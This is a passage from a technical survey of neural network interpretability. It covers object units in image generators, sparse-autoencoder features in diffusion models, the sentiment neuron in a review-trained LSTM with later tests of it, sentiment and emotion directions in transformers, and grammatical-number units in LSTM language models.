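Bau and colleagues outlined the objects in the generated pictures with a segmentation network, which assigns pixels to categories and was trained on photographs labeled by people. The generator was trained without these labels, but the scores measure agreement with the segmentation network's outlines rather than with the objects themselves.

The segmentation network has an average IoU of only 23.4% on objects and cannot recognise anything outside its vocabulary. One living-room unit consistently responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, for which the network had no label. In distorted bedrooms from an older GAN, the network falsely detected sky, ground and buildings. Filtering out units associated with unrealistic pictures removed these false matches.

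Bau and colleagues checked the labels by asking people to describe the pictures that most activated each of 512 living-room units. For 201 units, at least half the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these, and most raters judged 149 of those labels accurate. In one disagreement, people called a unit "sofa" after seeing the 20 pictures that activated it most, but across 1,000 pictures it responded mostly to ceilings.

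### Removing trees and adding doors

A unit can match an object's outline without helping to draw the object. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues ranked the units of one layer by their intersection over union (IoU) with trees and set the top 20 of 512 to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

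The earlier study chose the units more directly. Bau and colleagues defined the *average causal effect* of a set of units as the average amount of an object in the picture when the set is forced on, minus the average when it is forced off. Trying every set of 20 units would take far too long, so they gave each unit a number α between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly it is forced on or off. If the unit's activation is *r*, forcing it off changes this to (1 − α)*r*, and forcing it on changes it to α*k* + (1 − α)*r*, where *k* is its average activation where the object appears. They optimised the α values to make the causal effect large, with a penalty to keep the values small, and then kept the 20 units with the highest values. For trees, sets chosen this way had a stronger effect than sets chosen by IoU, so the units that best predict an object are not always the ones that matter most for drawing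 it.

In conference rooms, switching off a set of 20 units linked to people, curtains or windows removed most of those objects. Switching off 20 units linked to tables or chairs made them smaller or sparser but rarely removed them entirely. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The researchers suggest that the generator has learned which objects are optional, because a conference room needs chairs and a bedroom needs a window. A simpler explanation is that common objects depend on more units, so switching off 20 is not enough to remove them. Removing larger sets of chair units would help to decide between the two explanations.

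Another experiment shows that the choice of units matters. The researchers looked for visible flaws in the pictures that activated each unit most strongly, and picked 20 units that seemed to cause the flaws. Switching these off lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time.

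Forcing units on gave less consistent results. Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in the church generator to a fixed high value at one position in the map. A door appeared when that position was on a building, particularly where there was already a window, and its size, angle and style suited the wall. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The change at the fourth layer grew as it passed through the later layers, but less in trees and sky than on buildings. Bau and colleagues did not work out how the later layers suppress the change.

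I read these results as evidence for a sparse code with considerable redundancy. Twenty units out of 512 have a large and fairly specific effect, which a code spread evenly over the layer would not produce. But removing them left nearly half the tree area, and whether a door appears also depends on the activations around it. The researchers found that objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so they switched units in sets.

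### Networks without object units

Some networks learn without labels by generating pictures, but many self-supervised networks learn from puzzles, such as putting shuffled pieces of a picture in order. Bau and colleagues compared several such networks with networks trained on labels, all using AlexNet or a design derived from it. Training on scene labels produced detectors for the most concepts. The self-supervised networks had many units for textures and relatively few for objects.

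The kinds of units a network learned depended on its training task. A network that predicted the sound accompanying a video frame had some units for objects, perhaps because people and cars make noise. One that added colour to grey pictures had almost no colour units, since it never received colour as input. The researchers hypothesise that units come to represent what the training task requires, and textures may be enough for colouring a picture. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) trained a network to write captions and found many object units. This fits the hypothesis because captions name objects, but people wrote the captions, so the network did not learn without labels.

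Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Self-Supervision*, reported no units specialised in objects such as dog faces, even in the higher layers. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the network they inspected had learned from crops and distortions of a single photograph, and they judged its units by eye from the pictures that activated them most. They add that the finding agrees with others' observations of networks trained on many pictures.

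Their linear probes are more informative. A linear classifier on the fifth layer of an AlexNet named the correct one of 1,000 categories for 50.5% of pictures when the network had been trained with labels, 28.0% when it had been trained with the same self-supervised method on 1.3 million pictures, 16.0% when it had been trained on the single photograph, and 14.1% when its weights were random. The single-photograph network, which had no object units, therefore had hardly any object information in that layer that a linear probe could read. Its lack of object units is weak evidence about whether a network that has such information would encode it in single units.

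Differences in task and data may explain why the generators had so many object units. The most obvious difference is the task, since a generator has to produce every part of a convincing kitchen, while a network that restores colours can often succeed using only local texture. The data may matter as much. A generator that draws only kitchens has 512 units in a layer for a fairly short list of common objects, whereas most of the self-supervised networks had 256 units in the layer tested and had to handle a much wider range of pictures. Superposition is less necessary when there are more units and fewer concepts to represent.

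Differences in network design may also contribute. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors in an AlexNet trained with labels, perhaps because it lets training rotate the layer's axes more easily. Asano and colleagues used AlexNets with batch normalisation. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because *GAN Dissection*, unlike *Network Dissection*, tuned its thresholds to each concept. Training a generator and a self-supervised network on the same kitchen images, then scoring both the same way, would help distinguish between some of these explanations.

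The older puzzles are also a poor guide to self-supervised learning in general. Prince and colleagues tested more recent networks and found many units that preferred faces or scenes, although it is easier to show that a unit prefers a category than that it matches an object's outline.

### From units to learned features in diffusion models

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps. They are usually trained on captioned pictures to follow written prompts, so an object unit in one would not show that the concept can arise without labels. Researchers have also largely stopped looking for such units. *Revelio* (2024) calls the search for interpretable components directly in a diffusion model's activations "not viable".

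The usual replacement for single units is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer rather than to a single unit. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) describes its interventions on a diffusion model as similar to those of Bau and colleagues, but on sparse features instead of neurons. Some evidence suggests that the features are easier to interpret. In a small pilot test in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a language model was given pictures made to represent 100 random neurons and 100 random features of a vision network, and it rated the features as substantially clearer.

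In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a single feature can change a picture. They chose a feature to match a description such as "red dress" and added its direction to the activations inside the outline of the dress at every step. Across 1,000 cases, the best sparse autoencoders achieved 78% to 86% of the improvement from a reference direction that used all the units and was computed from a picture of the desired result. The researchers used SigLIP 2, an image-text model, both to select the features and to score the pictures, and they kept the strength with the highest score in each case, so the absolute gains are probably somewhat inflated. The edits also changed colours, materials and other attributes, which is easier than adding a door where there was none.

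*ESSI* (2026) is the closest successor to *GAN Dissection*. It uses outlines to label each position as belonging to a concept or not, ranks the features, and searches for the smallest set from which a linear classifier reaches 95% accuracy. It then tests the same set by removing and inserting the concept. According to *ESSI*, no earlier work on diffusion models had started from a named concept and measured both removal and insertion for the same features.

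Some recent research still studies raw units. In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) examined the few units with by far the largest average activations in five current generators, including versions of FLUX and Qwen-Image. Setting these units to zero ruined the pictures, while removing equally many units with very small averages had little effect. In one FLUX model, the researchers used the 12 units with the largest averages to divide each picture into two regions. At the best layer, this division matched the outline of the main subject with an average IoU of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the 12 units with the smallest averages. The method separates the subject from the background whatever the subject is, so it does not identify a unit for a particular kind of object, such as dogs or doors.

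A generator may still be able to draw something after switching off units has stopped it from doing so. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traced a diffusion model's copies of training pictures to individual neurons and reported that removing these neurons prevented the copying. *Finding DoRI* (2025) found that the memorised pictures were still in the model after such removals. Many different inputs could trigger the same picture, and different methods identified different weights as responsible for it. The tree and door experiments did not test whether the generator could be made to draw the missing object in some other way while its 20 units stayed off.

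## A sentiment unit in a model of product reviews

Bau and colleagues had to switch off 20 units together to remove about half of the trees from generated pictures of churches. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever came closer to finding one unit for one concept. In a network trained only to predict the next character in product reviews, they found a unit whose value after the last character indicates whether a review is positive or negative. Other researchers have since retrained the network and examined how much information about sentiment it contains without that unit.

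### A month of predicting the next byte

In 2017, classifiers trained with labels still beat methods that learned sentence representations without them. Radford and colleagues thought the training text might be part of the reason, since one prominent method had learned from books but was tested on reviews of consumer goods. They instead used 82 million Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes of text, which more closely matched the test data.

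The network was a multiplicative LSTM with a single recurrent layer of 4,096 units. In this variant of the LSTM, the incoming byte changes how the old state affects the new one. After each byte, the network assigned a probability to every possible next byte, and training raised the probability of the byte that followed. One pass through the reviews took a month on four graphics processors. The finished model encoded text at an average of 1.12 bits per byte, compared with 8 for a uniform guess.

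The researchers then ran labelled texts through the frozen network, recorded all 4,096 cell values after the last character, and trained a logistic regression probe on them. They replaced line breaks in the texts with spaces because line breaks separated reviews in the training data and might have made the network reset its state.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, the probe reached 91.8%, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system, a combination of 30 models. According to *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper, the probe needed only 11 labelled sentences to match one earlier network trained on 6,920, and 232 to match the 30-model system. It did less well on tasks further from reviews. It had no particular advantage at telling subjective from objective sentences, and it was poor at judging how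 closely image captions are related.

### What the L1 penalty does

The small number of labels was a clue that few units mattered. A probe on 4,096 units has 4,096 weights, and with a few hundred examples it can easily fit accidents of the sample. Radford and colleagues therefore added an *L1 penalty*. Their probe minimised

prediction error + λ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|,

where *w*ⱼ is the weight on unit *j* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight away from zero costs λ for each unit of its size, so the weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it reduces the error by more than that. The more common L2 penalty adds up squared weights instead. A tiny weight then costs almost nothing, and nearly all of the weights end up small but not zero.

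Suppose two units carry the same signal, but the first has twice the range of the second. The probe's weights must give a combined signal of 1, so 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1. Using only the first unit requires a weight of 0.5, for an L1 sum of 0.5. Taking half of the signal from each unit requires weights of 0.25 and 0.5, for an L1 sum of 0.75. Minimizing the L1 penalty therefore gives the second unit a weight of zero. The L2 penalty is smallest when the probe uses both units, with weights of 0.4 and 0.2.

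OpenAI wrote that the trained probe "used surprisingly few of the learned units", and one of these had by far the most influence. The small number is weak evidence about the rest of the network because, as in the example with two units, an L1 probe discards a unit that repeats what a stronger one already provides. A weight of zero therefore does not mean that a unit lacks the information.

### One number per review

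The clearest results come from IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews. Radford and colleagues plotted a histogram of the unit's final value for these reviews and found two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive, with little overlap. A single threshold between the peaks classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. The probe on all 4,096 units classified 92.88% correctly, or about 145 more of the 25,000 reviews.

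Luck cannot explain this score, because with so many test reviews the best of 4,096 useless units would score only about 51%. A more demanding comparison is a classifier trained with labels on counts of words and short phrases. It reached 91.87%, so the sentiment of these reviews is not hard to detect from such counts. But that classifier combines a very large number of counts, while the network had condensed nearly the same information into one number before anyone supplied a label. Radford and colleagues did not report a score for an untrained copy of the network.

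Plotting the unit's value after every character shows how it changes over a review. It shifts sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous", and it also moves at the ends of phrases and sentences. In a sentence that ends "got lost in the film", the value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment and suspect that the final state reflects the last few sentences of a long document more than the whole.

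This may be one reason why the method did less well on Yelp's reviews of businesses. The full probe's accuracy seemed to level off there. Using ten thousand times as many labelled reviews raised it by little more than one point, to 95.22%, and a linear classifier on phrases of up to five words did slightly better, at 95.64%. The researchers also point out that hospitality and atmosphere matter in a restaurant review but rarely come up in a review of a phone cable.

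### Fixing the unit while the model writes

Radford and colleagues showed that the sentiment unit influences what the model writes. They had the model generate text by repeatedly choosing a next byte from its own predictions, and they held the unit at +1 or −1 at every step. With the unit at +1, the model produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money.

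The published evidence for this is ten sample texts, five for each setting. Three of the five negative samples contain some praise, including "Great little item" and "great product but no seller". In a later version of the paper, Radford and colleagues acknowledged that negative samples sometimes include positive sentences. They suggested the training data might be responsible, since it has more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. They did not measure how often clamping produces the intended sentiment.

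Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, did measure something close to it. They gave a similar 4,096-unit network 1,000 real reviews from Amazon and 1,000 from Yelp, and generated 20 continuations of each review. They then used a separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, to check whether each continuation had the same sentiment as the original review.

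| Share of continuations that kept the sentiment | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Network left alone | 63.2% | 71.0% |
| Sentiment unit clamped to match | 70.7% | 70.1% |

Clamping added 7.5 points on Amazon, well beyond the sampling error, and made no detectable difference on Yelp. Even with the unit clamped, nearly three in ten continuations had the wrong sentiment. The test used a different network from the original, and the starting text also influences what follows, so the figures don't apply directly to Radford and colleagues' experiment. But they suggest that the unit is one of several influences on sentiment, and less of a "direct dial", as OpenAI called it, than the sample texts make it seem.

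### Why a single unit might form

Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the network represents sentiment so compactly, and they offer two guesses. One is that tracking sentiment helps the network with its training task, predicting later bytes. A reviewer who has just called a blender useless is more likely to write "waste of money" next than "highly recommend". This explains why the network would represent sentiment, but not why it would do so compactly, since a pattern across hundreds of units would help prediction just as much.

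Their other guess concerns the LSTM's arithmetic. At each step, a unit's cell value *c* changes according to

new *c* = *f* × old *c* + *i* × *g*,

where *g* is the new content and *f* and *i* are the gates for old and new content, each between 0 and 1. Every unit has its own gates and its own cell value. This may favour giving each quantity its own unit.

A network can more simply keep sentiment *s* and discard topic *t* at the end of a sentence if each has its own unit, because the gates *f* can then always be 1 for *s* and 0 for *t*. If the units instead hold the mixtures *s* + *t* and *s* − *t*, the right gates depend on the current values. For example, when *s* = 1 and *t* = 0.5, the units hold 1.5 and 0.5, and removing the topic should leave both at 1. The first unit would need a gate of 0.67 and the second a gate of 2, but a gate cannot exceed 1. The network would have to add new content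 to raise the second value to 1.

Radford and colleagues did not test either guess. They note that earlier LSTM language models had units for simpler features, such as whether the text was inside a quotation. If the gates matter, networks without them should be less likely to represent sentiment in a single unit, and transformers provide a rough test of this.

### Training a probe without the unit

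The title of the original announcement made the unit famous, and OpenAI wrote that the unit contains "almost all of the sentiment signal". To check this, *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) used the published network and trained three probes on each of four datasets. One probe received all the final cell values, one only the sentiment unit, and one every unit except the sentiment unit. Of the four datasets, SST and MR contain single sentences or short texts about films, CR contains short product reviews, and IMDB contains full-length film reviews.

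| Units given to the probe | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |

Using only the sentiment unit lowers the score by 0.8 points on IMDB and by about three points on each of the other datasets. Long reviews tend to repeat the same opinion many times, which probably gives the unit more chances to end up on the right side of the threshold. A short text may contain only one indirect cue.

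Deleting the unit hardly changes the probe's accuracy on any of the four datasets. Donnelly and Roegiest take a slight improvement on SST as a sign that the unit can hurt performance, but the probe got only two more of the 1,821 test sentences right without it. They also deleted each of the other units in turn, and the most helpful deletion raised the score to 92.15%, or seven more correct sentences. Since this was the best result from 4,096 deletions, it may well be a selection effect.

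Their stronger evidence comes from 1,000 random groups of 100 units, each drawn from the model's 4,096. They trained a probe for SST on each group. The scores formed a bell-shaped curve, and the sentiment unit's score fell in the lower tail, so most groups did better than that unit alone. Only about 24 of the groups would have included it by chance. Some other single units also came close to its score.

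A probe on 100 units can fit 100 weights to the labels, while a probe on the single unit can fit only one, so the comparison favors the larger probe. SST is also one of the unit's worst datasets, and Donnelly and Roegiest did not report the same experiment for IMDB. Still, 100 units chosen at random could not reach such scores if the rest of the network encoded little about sentiment.

The two papers differ mainly in how they interpret a small gap between one unit and all units. Radford and colleagues concluded that almost everything the model retains about sentiment is in one unit. But the bottom row of the table shows that other units hold the same information. The unit alone is nearly sufficient for a probe on long reviews and clearly less so on short texts, but a probe does not need it for either.

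Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit's value from the probe's inputs after the network had processed the text, so their test doesn't show whether the network itself needs the unit. During processing, the unit worked normally, and its output helped set the gates and new content of all the other units at every step. Some of the sentiment information in the other 4,095 units may therefore have come from it. Neither paper reports ablating the unit during processing and then training a new probe on the remaining units.

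### "Wonderful" and "Terrible"

Donnelly and Roegiest also tested how much the last word matters. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in SST, the accuracy of the probe on all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, hardly better than guessing. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. One extra word made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten copies of "Wonderful" lowered accuracy to 50.30%.

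This test used all 4,096 values of the final state, and Donnelly and Roegiest gave no separate figures for the sentiment unit. A running estimate of local sentiment would probably be just as vulnerable. The weakness comes largely from reading the network at a single moment. When the researchers averaged each unit's value over the whole text and trained a probe on the averages, the probe scored 89.13% on SST with "Wonderful" added and 88.03% without it. The averages did worse than the final state on ordinary short texts and slightly better on IMDB. Combining the two gave the best IMDB score, 93.86%.

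### Training the network again

A unit found in a single trained network might be an accident of that training run. Radford and colleagues trained a second network with a slightly different way of expressing the weights. They chose its best unit on separate validation data, and that unit scored 92.42% on IMDB, almost the same as the original unit.

The chip maker NVIDIA repeated the experiment and cut the training time from a month to five days. According to an early guide to its code, *sentiment discovery*, the L1 probe kept 107 of 4,096 units and scored 91.27% on SST, while the strongest unit alone scored 86.71%. This gap of four and a half points is somewhat larger than the one Donnelly and Roegiest found in the original network.

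NVIDIA's unit had the opposite sign, with high values for negative reviews, and so did the unit in a network that Donnelly and Roegiest trained themselves. The guide mentions that the sign varies from one training run to another. This is expected, because reversing the sign of a unit's new content and of every weight that reads the unit's output leaves the network's predictions exactly the same. Nothing in training favors either version, and the only change needed in a threshold classifier is to label reviews positive below the threshold instead of above it.

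The amount of training text matters more. In *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, Denk (2018) trained smaller versions on 0.2 million, 2 million and 20 million Amazon reviews. No clear sentiment unit formed with 0.2 million, and accuracy rose with more text and more units. The best probe on all units reached about 87% on SST. There was no untrained copy for comparison, but the networks trained on 0.2 million reviews partly fill that role, because they had the same architecture and no clear sentiment unit. The concentration of sentiment in one unit therefore seems to come from learning and not just from the architecture.

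Denk also trained a network on 23,220 emails, and it developed a unit that helped to detect spam. In a preliminary version with 1,024 units, that unit alone scored 87%, compared with 91% for all the units together. A network trained on 57,650 song lyrics had no useful unit for telling happy songs from sad ones. A probe on all its units got only 62%, so the network had learned little about mood, and the lack of a useful unit does not show that mood was spread over many units.

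### From a unit to a direction

Researchers soon moved from LSTMs to transformers and began looking for directions rather than single units. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers trained only to predict the next token. They looked at the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token.

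The simplest of five methods for finding a sentiment direction subtracts the average activations for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. The resulting direction supplies the weights for summing a token's activations into a sentiment score. All five methods produced similar directions in the first layer of a small GPT-2, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. One method needed only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, without labels to distinguish them.

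None of these directions was concentrated on a few units. Tigges and colleagues expected this because the residual stream has no gates that act on each number separately. The layers read it and write to it through weighted sums. Rotating the whole list of numbers and adjusting the weights to match would give a model that behaves the same, so no single number has special status. This fits Radford and colleagues' guess about LSTM gates, but the two kinds of network differ in too many other ways for it to be much of a test. Neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers do apply a function to each value separately, so sentiment could still be concentrated there.

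To test whether the model uses the sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues removed it from every token at every layer of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. They used a direction that they had optimised to change the model's answers, and tested it on SST sentences that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, a loss of 76% of the accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. In a related test on a smaller Pythia model, they swapped only the sentiment score between a positive and a negative text. The optimised direction reversed 53.5% of the answers and simpler directions reversed only 12% to 17%, so the sentiment direction is somewhat less well defined than the high similarities suggest.

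Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect. The model apparently stores the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark that ends it, where later tokens read it. The LSTM's unit also changed most at the ends of phrases, but an LSTM must carry everything forward in one state, while a transformer can look back at any earlier token. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025), a study of Meta's Llama models, likewise found that the last token is not always the best place to read sentiment. Its probes worked best in the middle layers.

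### Sentiment and emotion in recent models

One direction does not capture everything that changes when a text turns from positive to negative. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) described 221 everyday events, such as a change to a restaurant booking. Each event had a good and a bad outcome, and each outcome appeared in eight styles, such as formal, casual or suitable for children. For each pair of texts, they subtracted the model's activations on the negative text from those on the positive text.

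Averaged over many events, these differences pointed almost the same way in every style, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98 to a shared direction. For individual pairs, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared difference. Both results can hold because averaging cancels whatever varies from one event to the next. Some of the remainder is surely just different wording, but Du and colleagues could also predict the style from it better than with shuffled labels in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. When they used this remainder to change the tone of Llama's writing, the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of the outputs.

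In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotions rather than just positive and negative sentiment. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each emotion. They then averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave one direction per emotion. These directions differed most along an axis from fear and panic to joy, which accounted for 26% of their variation and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The researchers were not very surprised, since they think word meanings alone might produce a similar arrangement.

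The directions also affect the model's behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Like the sentiment unit, these directions mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage rather than a lasting mood. The model had been trained as an assistant after learning to predict text, so the experiment does not show what training on prediction alone would have produced.

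van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found a similar axis from unpleasant to pleasant in two smaller open models, with peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in a version of Gemma 4. It appeared in different places, early in Gemma and only in the second half of Apertus. Within each model, the axis also pointed in different directions at different layers. A direction found at one layer may therefore be of little use at another, and the same would be true of any single number in the residual stream.

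Some researchers have recently returned to individual neurons, but test them in groups. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often each feed-forward neuron in two Llama 3.1 models was active for each of six emotions. They kept the 1% whose activity was most concentrated on particular emotions, which in the smaller model gave between 1,070 neurons for surprise and 1,882 for anger. Switching these neurons off is more informative than selecting them, because any network has a most selective 1%. Without its "disgust" neurons, the smaller model's accuracy at recognising disgust fell from 96.11% to 37.22%. Removing the "happiness" neurons hardly affected its recognition of happiness, and removing the "anger" neurons slightly improved its recognition of anger. The larger model could still recognise disgust without its "disgust" neurons.

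*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) describes a much smaller set of neurons. Switching off the two to four highest-ranked neurons in each layer sharply lowered the model's score along an emotion direction, and switching off as many as 128 per layer lowered it only a little more. The results may be compatible, because that score measures the model's internal activations, while Lee and colleagues measured its answers. A few neurons could supply most of the signal along one direction while others let the model recognise the emotion without it.

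## Grammatical number and syntax units in recurrent language models

Neither study of the sentiment unit ablated it while the network was still reading. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, ablated every unit of another LSTM, one at a time, to find those that carry grammatical number (singular or plural). In their task, the network needs this information several words after receiving it.

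### Agreement across an intervening noun

An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet". When the two are adjacent, a network can choose the right form by learning which words tend to follow each other. This method fails in "the boys near the car greet", where the noun just before the verb is singular but the structure of the sentence makes the plural "boys" the subject. The network has to keep the information that "boys" is plural while it processes "near the car", then use it at the verb.

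Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used subject-verb agreement to test language models. The network reads a sentence up to the verb and passes if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Most sentences are easy. A network trained with labels on only the nouns of each sentence still correctly predicted the number of about 95% of verbs in Wikipedia text. The hard sentences contain an *attractor*, a noun between the subject and the verb that has the opposite number from the subject. If the last noun before the verb is an attractor, a network that makes the verb agree with that noun will always be wrong.

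Linzen and colleagues trained a language model with only 50 hidden units. It chose the wrong verb form in about a third of sentences with one attractor and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. They concluded that an LSTM does not learn agreement by learning to predict the next word and needs direct training on grammar.

In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) got much better results from larger, carefully tuned LSTMs that also learned only to predict the next word. They trained the networks on about 80 million words of Wikipedia. On sentences with at least three words between the agreeing words, the best English networks averaged 81.0% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the content words with random ones of the same grammatical type, which produced sentences such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance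 and finds". Meaning doesn't help to choose the verb form in these sentences, but accuracy was still 74.1%, compared with 42.5% for always choosing the more common form.

These networks received no labels for grammatical number. Their input did not show the plural "-s" either, because "boy" and "boys" were separate entries in a list of 50,000 words.

### Ablating 1,300 units one at a time

Lakretz and colleagues tested one of these English networks, which has two layers of 650 LSTM units. They used templates and short word lists to generate 600 sentences for each combination of template and grammatical number. They fixed one unit's activation at zero, measured accuracy on all the templates, and repeated this for each of the 1,300 units.

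Two second-layer units, 776 and 988, stood out. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Example | All units | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet | 100% | – | – |
| the boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | – | 82% |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
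| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |

Without unit 776, the network does no better than chance on plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and without unit 988 it falls nearly to chance on singular subjects followed by a plural noun. No other unit consistently had an effect of this size. With 600 sentences, sampling error is about two points at most, which is too small to explain losses of 44 and 33 points, even in a search through 1,300 units.

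Each unit matters for only one grammatical number, so Lakretz and colleagues call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit, and refer to both as *long-range number units*. Removing the plural unit also lowered accuracy outside the templates, from 93.9% to 75.3% on natural sentences from Wikipedia. Removing the singular unit lowered accuracy on these sentences by less than 10 points.

Removing any single unit did not disrupt agreement between neighbouring words, or between words separated by one or two adverbs. With three words in between, as in "openly and deliberately", removing a long-range unit lowered accuracy by 17 to 20 points even without an attractor. Distance alone therefore makes the network depend more on the long-range units, and an attractor increases that dependence. When the intervening noun has the same number as the subject, some other part of the network still gets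 most verbs right.

### One sentence through the gates

Each LSTM unit has a forget gate *f* for its old cell value, an input gate *i* for new content and an output gate *o* for what it passes on. For word *t*, the forget gate is

*f*ₜ = σ(*W*·*x*ₜ + *U*·*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*),

where *x*ₜ is the input from the layer below and *h*ₜ₋₁ lists the outputs of all the units in the same layer after the previous word. *W* and *U* are learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The other two gates have the same form with their own weights. So does the new content *g*, except that it can range from −1 to 1. The cell value *c* and the output *h* are then

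*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ × *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ × *g*ₜ

*h*ₜ = *o*ₜ × tanh(*c*ₜ).

The tanh function keeps the output between −1 and 1. To carry a subject's grammatical number to its verb, a unit has to store the number, retain it, block interference from other nouns, and output it when the network predicts the verb. Here is the singular unit's activity on "the boy near the cars greets", with invented values that follow the pattern Lakretz and colleagues measured.

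| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | New content | Cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −1.17 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.17 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.17 |

At "boy", the forget gate clears the old value and the input gate lets in a negative number, which represents singular in this unit. The forget gate then stays open, which preserves the value. At "cars", the new content is positive, but the input gate is shut and the cell value does not change.

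The network has to predict the verb as soon as it has read "cars", so the output gate opens at that point. The unit's output is tanh(−1.17), or −0.82. Its weights to singular verb forms are mostly negative, and its weights to plural forms are mostly positive. If the weights were −2 for "greets" and 2 for "greet", the unit would raise the score of "greets" by 1.64 and lower the score of "greet" by the same amount.

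If the subject is "boys", the singular unit's input gate stays shut and its cell remains near zero, while the plural unit stores a negative value. This explains why ablating either unit harms performance on only one grammatical number. Setting the singular unit to zero changes little when it is already near zero.

The real units differ from the ideal in one way, which the table includes. Their input gates close only partly on the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this may help with compound nouns such as "boy scouts", where the second noun determines the number. The two units also inhibit each other. Each has positive weights to the other's input and forget gates but a negative output while it stores a number, so it pushes those gates towards zero.

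### Unit 1150 and the depth of a sentence

The singular unit's input gate opens for a subject but has to stay shut for a noun inside the phrase that follows the subject. The word alone is not enough to set the gate correctly, because the same noun can play either role. Lakretz and colleagues therefore looked for units that track sentence structure and could control the gates.

The researchers measured structure by *syntactic depth*, the number of phrases still open at a given word in the sentence's tree diagram. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are", where the subject phrase has ended. Depth tends to rise with a word's position, so a unit that only counted words could seem to track structure. To prevent this, they picked 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences so that every combination of position (7 to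 12) and depth (3 to 8) was equally common.

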